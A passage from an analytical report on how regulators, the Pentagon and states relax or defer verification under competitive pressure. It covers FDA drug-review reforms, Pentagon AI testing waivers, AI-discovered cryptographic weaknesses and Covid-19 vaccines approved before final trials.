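The FDA has also begun to use AI in its own work. Its staff have a language model, Elsa, that writes and summarises reports, and the agency announced in December 2025 that it would use AI agents to support reviews of products before they go on sale. People still make the decisions. But a reviewer who reads a summary of a 10,000-page application may miss whatever it leaves out, so the agency could end up handing part of the check to another AI without changing any rule. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will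 that change?*, reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed these tools, and the chief AI officer have since left. It is now unclear who is in charge of AI across the agency.

Models could replace evidence from animal tests sooner than other kinds of evidence. Companies have usually tested a new small-molecule drug on two animal species before giving it to people. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, says in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that one species may be enough in some cases, and that cell-based tests or computer models could reduce or replace animal tests in others. The FDA issued draft guidance on this in December 2025 and in March and May 2026.

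HHS gives reasonable grounds for the change. An animal test adds little when human data already exist, when the drug belongs to a well-understood class, or when animals are known to predict human reactions poorly. The risk of dropping the test is greatest for drugs with new targets or unfamiliar structures, and AI may be most useful for inventing such drugs. The FDA says it will take that novelty into account, but if it misjudges a case, volunteers in the phase 1 trial could be harmed.

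### Operation TrialBlazer and the competition with China

In June 2026, HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to bring early drug research back to the United States. The FDA formally launched the plan's main pilot on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

The acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, justified the pilot by saying that phase 1 trials were moving overseas and that this was "weakening the nation's position as a global leader in biomedical research". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also presented the pilot as an answer to the loss of trials to China, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

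HHS says that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021 and registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds in 2024, 39% of the world total. Australia also attracts companies, because some trials there need only a notification and can begin within 70 days.

HHS also points out that US companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to applying to start trials. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) gives 220 days for China. Only part of the US time is spent waiting for officials. Companies wait up to 60 days for the meeting and spend much of the remaining time preparing data, some of which the FDA says it never needed.

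Regulators have traditionally had a reason to be slow. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims are known and their families can complain to Congress, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. Competition with China lets politicians quote a number for the harm from delay. This competition may make the FDA more willing to take risks than concern for future patients did.

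A company that moves a trial to China still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States, so China's faster start lowers the standard for testing a drug on people much more than the standard for selling it. HHS acknowledges that China's most flexible route, which lets individual researchers start trials of some advanced therapies, compromises on oversight and quality.

### Cutting paperwork and cutting evidence

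Much of Operation TrialBlazer removes delay without removing any check. When a trial without federal funding takes place at several hospitals, each hospital's ethics board may review the same plan separately. The FDA is considering a rule that would require a single board for all of them. HHS says that ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, and the time legal departments spend negotiating budgets does not make anyone safer.

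The FDA's new pilot, the Expedited IND program, is also mostly about procedure. Outside institutions will help companies prepare their applications and assess them, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole. The agency keeps full authority over the decision, but the outside institutions can include contract research organisations, which get their income from drug companies and may not want to disappoint a client. The check will stay as strong only if the FDA's staff read the applications as carefully as before.

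Some of the changes let companies provide evidence later. The FDA has told companies that they don't need to perfect their commercial manufacturing process before phase 1, or show that the drug stays stable for longer than the trial will last. It expects that asking only for what a first trial requires could save 6 to 12 months. Deferring this evidence is fairly safe, since only a few people take the drug in phase 1 and the company has to supply the missing data before it can sell the drug.

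The largest reduction in evidence comes much later, at approval. Companies have typically run two large trials to show that a drug works. Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus supporting evidence, and new draft guidance describes a way for many drugs to qualify. Under that standard, Takeda might have needed only one of its two placebo-controlled trials.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drugs reach phase 3 and 40 of them work. Each trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't, which is the usual statistical threshold. If the FDA requires one successful trial, it approves 36 working drugs and, on average, 1.5 useless ones. If it requires two, it approves about 32 working drugs and almost no useless ones. Dropping the second trial therefore adds three or four working drugs, but raises the share of approved drugs that are useless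 from about 0.1% to 4%. Good supporting evidence would lower that 4%, but evidence that consists mainly of an AI model's predictions might not, especially if the company had used the same model to choose the drug.

Faster procedures will not fix a badly designed trial. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI clinical-trial company QuantHealth, as saying that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". QuantHealth has a commercial interest in trial design, but a study that HHS cites supports the point. It found that companies could have avoided 45% of the changes they made to trial plans after submitting them.

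### Medical software that patients use first

The FDA has gone further with medical software. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), which appears to summarise a report by the health news site STAT, describes a pilot that lets four companies offer AI tools to patients without the usual marketing authorisation. In return, the companies (Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind) must send the FDA data on how the tools perform in real use. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits.

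In this pilot, the FDA is deciding whether patients may use a piece of AI software. The decision doesn't involve any scientific claim produced by an AI system. The pilot is relevant because it shows a regulator openly deferring verification until after patients have started using a product. Deferral is easier to justify for software than for drugs, because a company can quickly switch off a faulty program, while a patient can't undo a dose already taken. For drugs, even the new draft guidance on approval calls for one well-controlled trial before sale.

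## Military programs: the Pentagon's power to waive AI testing rules

A drug company has to satisfy the FDA, but a military tests its own weapons and writes many of the rules for those tests. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, created a board that can waive some of these rules to get AI to troops faster.

The rules cover AI systems and weapons, not the scientific claims an AI system produces, so they are only indirect evidence of how a military would treat an AI-generated finding.

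### The memo of 9 January

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth does not define the term or give evidence for the comparison.

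Hegseth wants troops to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also names seven priority projects, from new ways of fighting with AI to office software, and gives each six months to produce a first demonstration. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, must measure how quickly these projects deploy their systems, how much people use the systems and how they affect missions. Hegseth does not ask for error rates. The closest measure is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he introduces in a passage about keeping social ideology out of AI models.

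He then orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, network security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Just as a blocker to data sharing prevents sharing, a blocker to testing could be something that prevents testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees the testing rules themselves as obstacles. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), expects the changes to shorten testing. Hegseth's speech three days later does not settle the question because he used almost the same wording, according to Lopez's report for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

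The new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is in charge of setting it up. His testimony to Congress, *Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), states that he also oversees the CDAO and the centre that manages the department's test ranges. He therefore has to deliver AI quickly and also controls the board that can waive AI testing rules.

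### Tests that Congress requires

The board cannot waive an act of Congress. By law, a major defense acquisition program, broadly one of the most expensive weapons, cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing. In these tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic combat conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress established in 1983, must approve the test plan and report on the results. The manufacturer's employees generally cannot help run the tests.

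Under the law, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or program documents also does not count as an operational test. Congress wrote this long before modern AI, but it would stop the Pentagon from using an AI system's prediction, instead of a test with real troops, to show that a new missile works.

A separate law requires live-fire tests, in which the military fires real munitions at a vehicle to see whether the crew would survive, or fires a new missile at a realistic target. The defense secretary can waive full live-fire testing only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. According to CBS News, the test office oversees both kinds of test for every major program.

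But many AI systems are not major programs. The services can also use a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps and falls outside the test office's formal mandate. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts on this route. The office's staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes this as a concern but does not say that any service has done it.

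A Pentagon directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Because this is the department's own policy, the board could presumably waive much of it.

### What the board has waived

No list of the board's waivers seems to be public. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) credits the Pentagon with removing barriers to AI that were "long overdue for removal", but does not name any waivers. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026), the head of the CDAO, discussed the AI strategy at length without mentioning the board. He said his office can now award some contracts in as little as 45 days instead of years, though the time saved may come entirely from cutting paperwork.

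The memo is therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted the power to relax its tests, but weak evidence that it has relaxed any particular test. The Pentagon has also been writing new rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on such software took effect in September.

Waivers do not seem to have made the priority projects fast. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and has said nothing about the projects' status. They blame shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, which waivers cannot fix.

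### Fewer people to do the testing

The Pentagon had reduced its capacity to check weapons before Hegseth wrote the AI memo. In May 2025 he ordered the test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office later grew back to 45 posts.

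The recovery was uneven. GAO found that the land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to four and had only five in January 2026, while the cyber unit fell from ten to five and was back up to nine.

The office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The number had not fallen below 237 in the several years before 2025. Some programs had finished their tests, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

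Staff told GAO that they had taken on too many programs, including some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in restoring their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops this way, though a smaller office is also less likely to find such faults.

GAO's October report on AI oversight, *Artificial Intelligence*, says that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had then filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The office mainly provides guidance and the individual services carry it out, so its three staff did not have to test all 378 systems themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026)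 reports from the same audit that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap that they would have liked to discuss. The gap began before Hegseth took office, so his push for speed cannot fully explain it. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

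Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell it generative AI models. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August the department had missed all three deadlines.

The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, are from 2024. In tests by an army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Stanley says that Maven and a related data system have since helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven may have improved a lot since the tests, but no public test shows whether it has. The Pentagon could wait for evidence or use the system it had, and it would have the same choice with AI-generated science, although identifying a target is not a scientific finding.

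### The case for speed

Soldiers can die because a useful weapon arrives late. In the January speech, Hegseth said that the United States was "playing a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences" by developing technology too slowly, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). He had made the argument more precisely two months earlier, in a speech quoted by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more faulty purchases if troops faced less danger overall.

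This can be a good argument. Suppose new software for shooting down drones would save five lives a month if it works, and a full test takes two months. There is a 20% chance that the software has a fault that would cause 30 deaths before anyone noticed. On average, using it immediately saves eight lives (0.8 × 10) and causes six deaths (0.2 × 30), so the army should use it first and test it later. But if the test takes only two weeks, using the software immediately saves just two lives on average and still causes six deaths, so the army should wait for the test.

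The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for skipping a test depends heavily on how long the test takes. An army that invests in faster tests will less often have a good reason to skip them. The example also assumes that people are dying now. In peacetime, a two-month delay does far less harm unless the new weapon would have deterred an attack.

Some of the Pentagon's procedures are slow. Before software can run on a military network, officials have to approve its security, which Kane and Chaudhry say can take 12 to 18 months. By then, the company that makes an AI model may have replaced it several times. *Outpaced*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that one part of the military is supposed to be able to reuse another's approval, but that this has not worked as well as intended. GAO has made 13 recommendations for more iterative weapons testing, with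 testers involved from the start, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up security approvals but keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does what its vendor claims. A security review can show that a program is safe to install on a network, but not that it can tell a tank from a school bus. They want universities and federally funded research centres to run the independent tests so that the Pentagon does not have to trust the vendor.

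They also cite the Patriot air defence system. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members. The batteries ran largely automatically, and a later inquiry found that their operators had no good way to question the system's output. Patriot had been through decades of testing, so testing does not catch every fault, but a language model that the Pentagon deploys 30 days after release will have had much less testing.

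Another objection is legal. Ordinarily a program must pass a test or justify an exception, but with a board set up to remove barriers, the testers may have to justify the test. Hegseth also wants AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which leaves the government responsible for deciding when a model is reliable enough, even though it has lost many of the people who would do that work.

### From weapons to scientific findings

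The closest link between this policy and AI-generated findings is the Genesis Mission, a US AI-for-science program that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, which is meant to combine government data and supercomputers in a single platform where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. The Pentagon has committed more than $1.5 billion to the mission, and Hegseth promises in his memo to support the platform and use it to develop weapons.

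The executive order asks the Department of Energy to review which national laboratories have robots that could carry out experiments under an AI system's direction, so it proposes to automate experiments rather than accept AI findings unchecked. Running an experiment is a better check than asking a language model to review its own paper, because an AI system cannot control how a metal behaves under heat. But the system can still choose the wrong experiment. The agents in *FrontierPhysics* often ran checks that shared the mistake they were supposed to find, and an agent in charge of a robotic laboratory could do the same with real equipment. The order also sets no general standard for how much independent checking a finding needs before an agency relies on it.

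Open Arsenal, one of the priority projects in Hegseth's memo, comes closer to using findings before anyone has checked them. Its purpose is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". For example, an AI system might examine data from a captured missile and conclude that a certain radio signal will confuse the missile's guidance. This is a scientific claim, and engineers could test it by sending the signal to the captured missile. If they have only hours, they may defer verification and load the signal into their jammers untested, so that a crew under attack would be the first to learn whether it works.

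It may still be the right decision, because if the old signal does not work either, the crew loses little by trying the new one. The risk is much greater if trusting the finding leads them to switch off a defence that works or fly into an area they would otherwise have avoided.

The Pentagon has also tried to speed up physical tests. Michael told Congress that engineers had flown and recovered a reusable hypersonic test vehicle twice within 24 days. A laboratory that can fly a new design every month has much less reason to rely on a model's prediction than one that must wait a year.

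Michael's main example of AI saving time is less reassuring. An army corps used the Pentagon's AI platform to write a full set of orders for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Such orders usually take six to nine months and run to more than 2,000 pages. He describes the time and staff saved, but not how anyone checked the pages or whether the orders were any good. An exercise is a sensible place to test AI-written orders, since mistakes there do less harm than in a real operation.

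### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, governments had to decide how to act on an AI-generated finding with military importance. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

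The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, had already called on 2 December for those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat either.

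This was closed verification, in which specialists checked the finding but outsiders have to trust their conclusion. The secrecy is reasonable because a mathematician who could read the proof could also use it to attack systems that still rely on the old algorithms. It also gives the people who run those systems time to replace them.

It is harder to tell how independent the checks were. Two companies reached the result separately, but they have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, that would be strong replication. The British agency may have worked through the mathematics itself or only reviewed what the Americans showed it. A company can easily prove some attacks without revealing them, for example by decrypting a message that outsiders have encrypted. But this works only for a practical attack, and a weakness that poses no immediate threat may be too slow to demonstrate.

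The NSA also had little to lose by acting early. The US government was already planning to move to the new standards, so if the finding had been wrong, the networks would have spent some money sooner than necessary and still ended up with better protection. If it was right, waiting for public review might have let an adversary read their secrets. Under the earlier rule, the loss from a false finding was small and the value of time was high. The finding was a reason for caution, and acting quickly on such a finding is much safer than acting quickly on a finding that a new weapon is ready.

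Cryptography has a long history of checks done in secret, and outsiders have sometimes needed years to learn how good those checks were. In the 1970s, after consulting the NSA, IBM kept secret its reasons for part of the design of DES, a US encryption standard. Many academics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well, because its designers had already known about it. The NSA deserved less trust over Dual_EC_DRBG, a way of generating random numbers that it promoted in the 2000s. Academics showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. The US standards agency dropped it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had deepened the suspicion.

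### How secrecy hides bad checks

A military that secretly skips a test has as little reason to fear bad publicity as an AI company does with its internal research, and classification law also helps it keep the secret. If the weapon fails, the enemy may find out before the public does, and officials can cite this as a reason not to discuss the failure.

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, from the Second World War, is an extreme example. Its new exploder was supposed to detonate beneath a ship when it sensed the ship's magnetic field. The navy hardly tested the exploder with live warheads before the war, because it wanted to keep the device secret and considered torpedoes too expensive. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded too early or hit their targets without exploding. The bureau that had developed them at first blamed the submarine crews. The navy did not correct the main faults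 until late 1943, nearly two years after it entered the war.

Each fault also hid others. Crews could not discover that the contact trigger was weak as long as the torpedo was passing under its target. A few dozen live shots in the 1930s might have exposed all of these faults, using up only some torpedoes and old ships. Instead, crews risked their lives attacking enemy ships with weapons that did not work.

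American law also limits how much of the loss falls on those who decide. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1950, members of the armed forces have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service. In 1988 the court extended some protection to manufacturers, in a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open a helicopter's escape hatch. A contractor is usually not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about. Because the last condition covers only known dangers, a manufacturer that tests less may be no worse off in court.

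Commanders care about their troops, and a general whose weapon kills its own crew can lose their career, so the share of the loss that the Pentagon bears is well above zero. But the Pentagon can still escape much of the loss despite a budget of around a trillion dollars a year, unlike Shavell's firms, which escape it because they have too little money to pay.

Secret research can still be checked well. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so its weapons scientists rely on computer models, smaller experiments and inspections of ageing parts. Two rival laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's work, and their directors must report every year on whether the weapons still function. Outsiders cannot see the details, but each laboratory knows enough to find the other's mistakes and takes some professional pride in doing so. The Pentagon could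 check secret AI findings the same way, by giving them to a second team that uses a different model and has a reason to prove the first team wrong.

Public bodies outside the Pentagon can also examine it. GAO audits the Pentagon for Congress and revealed the empty posts in the AI office. Independent advice to the Pentagon may become harder for the public to see. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon would not say whether its new science board will meet in public, as one of its predecessors did, or in private, as the other did.

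### China's military

No Chinese equivalent of Hegseth's memo or the GAO audits seems to be public, and the People's Liberation Army does not publish test results for its AI systems. Its best-documented early use of new science is a Covid-19 vaccine that it approved for its own troops in 2020, before the final trials, but AI did not produce that vaccine.

Some Chinese specialists worry that military AI is unreliable. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts discussing poor data, untrustworthy systems and problems with testing. These experts are not commanders, and a call for better testing may mean either that the army takes testing seriously or that it tests too little.

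The available documents are not good evidence that the US military is more reckless than China's, because a Chinese general who waived a test would probably leave no public trace. In the US, Hegseth's memo, the test office's staff numbers and the complaints of people who lost colleagues there are all public.

The American and Chinese militaries may also overestimate how far ahead the other is. American officials boast about how quickly they deploy AI, and China parades its new weapons, but neither side publicizes its failed tests. Each may therefore skip checks to catch up with a rival that is having the same problems.

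## States in a race: Covid-19 vaccines released before final trials

In 2020, militaries, governments, established drug companies and a few younger firms had to choose between using a Covid-19 vaccine after small early trials and waiting for large ones. They made their choices within about seven months and could see what the others were doing, so this is the closest earlier test of who relaxes verification first and how rivals respond. However, scientists developed the vaccines by ordinary means, without AI-generated findings, and drug regulators broadly agreed that a large phase 3 trial was the proper check. The episode is therefore better evidence about incentives than about how people would judge an AI system's work.

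### China starts with its soldiers

China's armed forces were the first to approve a Covid-19 vaccine before final trials. On 25 June 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands them, approved Ad5-nCoV for military use for one year. The armed forces had helped make the vaccine, which the Chinese company CanSino Biologics developed with a military research institute. Researchers had unblinded the phase 2 trial, learning who had received the vaccine and who the placebo, only two weeks before the approval, according to Global Times' *COVID-19 vaccine receives special military drug approval in China* (2020).

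CanSino said the trials had proved the vaccine safe and shown some efficacy, according to Reuters' *CanSino's COVID-19 vaccine candidate approved for military use in China* (2020). "Efficacy" could only mean an immune response, because trials of a few hundred people are too small to show whether a vaccine prevents illness. It is also unclear whether the army was in a hurry. CNN (2020) pointed out that China had repeatedly described its forces as unaffected by the pandemic. However, an outbreak in a barracks spreads quickly, and a commander might not want to wait for one.

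China next began vaccinating civilians on 22 July, after health officials applied for emergency use on 4 April and the cabinet approved a plan on 24 June (Sixth Tone, 2020). The law allowed this only for a limited time and for people at high risk, such as medical and customs workers. The government disclosed the programme a month after it started and did not say which vaccine people had received (Barrett, 2020, *China has been vaccinating key workers with unapproved COVID-19 vaccines for weeks*). By mid-November, nearly a million people had taken vaccines from state-owned Sinopharm, whose trials were still running (McGregor, 2020, *A Chinese vaccine maker says it's inoculated 1 million people*).

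A million doses given outside a trial are a poor substitute for one. Doctors can notice common side effects, but without a placebo group they cannot tell whether the vaccine prevented any infections, especially in a country with few cases. China had so few infections that it was hard to run a proper trial there, so Sinopharm ran a large one in the United Arab Emirates.

China was more careful with the general public. Its regulators waited until 30 December to approve a Sinopharm vaccine for wider use, after the company had efficacy results. Bahrain, the Emirates and Egypt had already approved the same vaccine, according to The China Project's *China ramps up COVID-19 vaccinations, approves Sinopharm shot* (2021).

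### Russia claims to be first

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered a coronavirus vaccine. He said it was effective and had passed all the necessary tests, according to Meduza's *Putin announces registration of Russia's first coronavirus vaccine* (2020). The Gamaleya Institute, a state research centre, had developed it in coordination with the defence ministry. Russia called it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite.

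Researchers had tested the vaccine in two trials of 38 people each and published the results three weeks after Putin's announcement, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*. Only 20 people in each trial received both doses. Trials this small can measure antibodies and detect common side effects, but they cannot show that a vaccine works. In the later phase 3 trial, about 1.3% of the people on placebo caught Covid-19. At that rate, 76 unvaccinated people would have had about one case, too few to tell a useless vaccine from an excellent one. A side effect that affected one person in a thousand would have had only a 7% chance of appearing.

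The day before the registration, an association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia asked the health ministry to wait. It objected that Gamaleya had not completed trials on even hundreds of people. A senior official at the state health watchdog replied that several hundred volunteers had received the vaccine. The published trials included far fewer people. The health ministry's chief epidemiologist said the vaccine had proved safe and its effectiveness would be studied.

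Russian officials were fairly open about deferring verification. Moscow's mayor announced "post-registration research" on 40,000 people and invited residents to take part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The first volunteers enrolled in the phase 3 trial on 7 September, almost four weeks after registration.

### Nine companies and the FDA hold out

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine vaccine developers promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Merck, *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science*, 2020). The signatories included established companies such as Pfizer, Merck and Johnson & Johnson, but also Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. Moderna warned investors in the same press release that no commercial product using its mRNA technology had ever been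 approved. It accepted the same limit as the established companies, even though a startup's incentives are supposed to favour announcing first. But it was hardly desperate, since it had government funding and its shares were worth billions.

The pledge set no minimum length of follow-up or number of volunteers, and no penalty for breaking it. The companies left those details to "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA".

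On 6 October, the FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so that at least half of the volunteers would have been observed for that long. It also wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group to help rule out that the vaccine made the disease worse.

Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained the two months of follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks of vaccination. Protection that depends on the body's earliest antibodies might also start to fade in the second month, and a shorter trial would miss this. They warned that shortening the follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation.

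To publish the rule, the FDA had to resist the White House, which had reportedly blocked it, apparently because the rule made authorisation before the November election unlikely (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). The agency first put five pages of its advice into briefing papers for a meeting of outside experts, and released the whole document hours later.

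Even so, the FDA was shortening its usual check. It generally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and some of its outside advisers thought two months was too short. The World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency list. Unlike Russia, the FDA still required a result from a large placebo-controlled trial before the public got the vaccine.

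The follow-up rule probably caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up. Russia had put off its efficacy check until after registering Sputnik V, and then hurried it. Two days after Pfizer's announcement, Sputnik V's developers reported 92% efficacy based on 20 cases of Covid-19, whereas Pfizer had waited for 94. Vlassov (2021), in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*, adds that the trial's public registration had not mentioned any such early analysis.

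### India approves Covaxin

On 3 January 2021 India's drug regulator authorised Covaxin, made by the Indian company Bharat Biotech, for restricted emergency use. The company had tested the vaccine on about 800 people in phases 1 and 2, and about 22,500 people had joined the phase 3 trial. The regulator therefore had far more safety data than Russia had the previous August, but it had no efficacy result. An official confirmed that day that the company was still generating efficacy data, according to Down To Earth's *CDSCO official says BB vaccine to be used in public*.

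The regulator allowed Covaxin's use "in clinical trial mode". According to Health Policy Watch's *India approves 2 vaccines for restricted emergency use* (2021), the health minister said this meant doctors would track everyone who received the vaccine as if they were in a trial. Like China's emergency programme, this could check safety but not efficacy, because there was no unvaccinated group for comparison.

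India was also less desperate for a vaccine than this suggests. On the day it approved Covaxin, it authorised a version of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which had published efficacy results from other countries. In a statement printed in The Statesman, the regulator said it approved Covaxin as an abundant precaution, to give the country more options. Bharat Biotech's chairman called the approval "a proud moment for the nation" (Bharat Biotech, 2021).

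### Sputnik V's results

The Lancet published the interim results of Sputnik V's phase 3 trial on 2 February 2021. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2021) had randomly assigned 21,977 adults in Moscow to vaccine or placebo, three to one. From the day of the second dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught Covid-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 on placebo. The risk was 0.107% in one group and 1.265% in the other. Efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine cuts the risk:

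1 − 0.107/1.265 = 91.5%

The published figure was slightly higher, at 91.6%, with a margin of error from 85.6% to 95.2%. By that figure, the vaccine was about as good as the best Western ones.

Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) complained in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V phase 3 trial* that Sputnik V's developers would release data only after the trial ended, and only with the approval of several parties, including a "security department". The developers had not published the full trial plan. Ten days after enrolment began, they had changed the main measure of success from cases after the first dose to cases after the second, without a public explanation. Some totals also did not add up. In one table, the age groups came to 338 people, but the stated total was 342.

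The strangest result was that the vaccine's efficacy was nearly the same in all five age groups, between 90.0% and 92.7%. Even if a vaccine protects everybody equally, chance should make the results vary more than that. Only 16 vaccinated people fell ill, about three per age group, so one extra case would change a group's efficacy by nearly three percentage points. Kyle Sheldrick, who led a later analysis, told Chemistry World that such uniform results do not happen in real data. His team estimated that fewer than one trial in 1,000 would produce them.

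That is suspicious, but it is not proof. Anyone who searches a long paper for odd patterns has a fair chance of finding one, and Bucci and colleagues ran 18 similar tests on other parts of the results without finding another major abnormality. Gamaleya attributed the numerical discrepancies to typing errors, according to The Moscow Times (2021). The developers could have settled much of the argument by letting outsiders examine the anonymised patient records. A leaked trial report later revealed more inconsistencies, including unexplained changes in the number of patients (The Moscow Times, *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data*).

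Early release can also undermine the final trial. Once a vaccine is available, volunteers on placebo want it, and refusing them is hard to justify. Vlassov notes that the Moscow trial stopped assigning people to placebo, and told those who had received it, about two months before the Lancet paper appeared. Western companies eventually did much the same, as he acknowledges, but they had first satisfied a regulator that their vaccines worked. Deferring verification is therefore riskier than it looks if using a finding ends the comparison that would have tested it.

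### The WHO and the European regulator

Sputnik V never obtained WHO's emergency listing or approval from the European Medicines Agency. Many poorer countries rely on these bodies because they cannot assess a vaccine themselves. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied these countries with vaccines, could distribute only those on WHO's list.

WHO inspected four factories. Its *Summary Report of Preliminary Inspection Findings* (2021) recorded concerns about one of them, in Ufa, over the integrity of its test data, the sterility of its filling process and its ability to trace batches. WHO stressed that the findings applied only to Ufa, but it suspended the application until it could inspect again. In October 2021 WHO was still waiting for data. The next inspections were due in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and inspectors could not book flights or use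 their credit cards in Russia, according to Think Global Health's *How Russia's Invasion Shot Down Sputnik V*.

In February 2021, the European Medicines Agency denied reports that it had received an application for Sputnik V. It began a review on 4 March, but the developers did not supply all the data it wanted. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made approval even less likely, though the review had already lasted almost a year by then.

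Early use alone does not explain these failures, because WHO listed three vaccines that governments had used before their final trial results: Sinopharm's in May 2021, Covaxin in November 2021 and CanSino's in May 2022. Their makers later supplied the evidence and passed inspection. Sputnik V's makers did not, so the missing follow-up hurt the vaccine more than its early use did.

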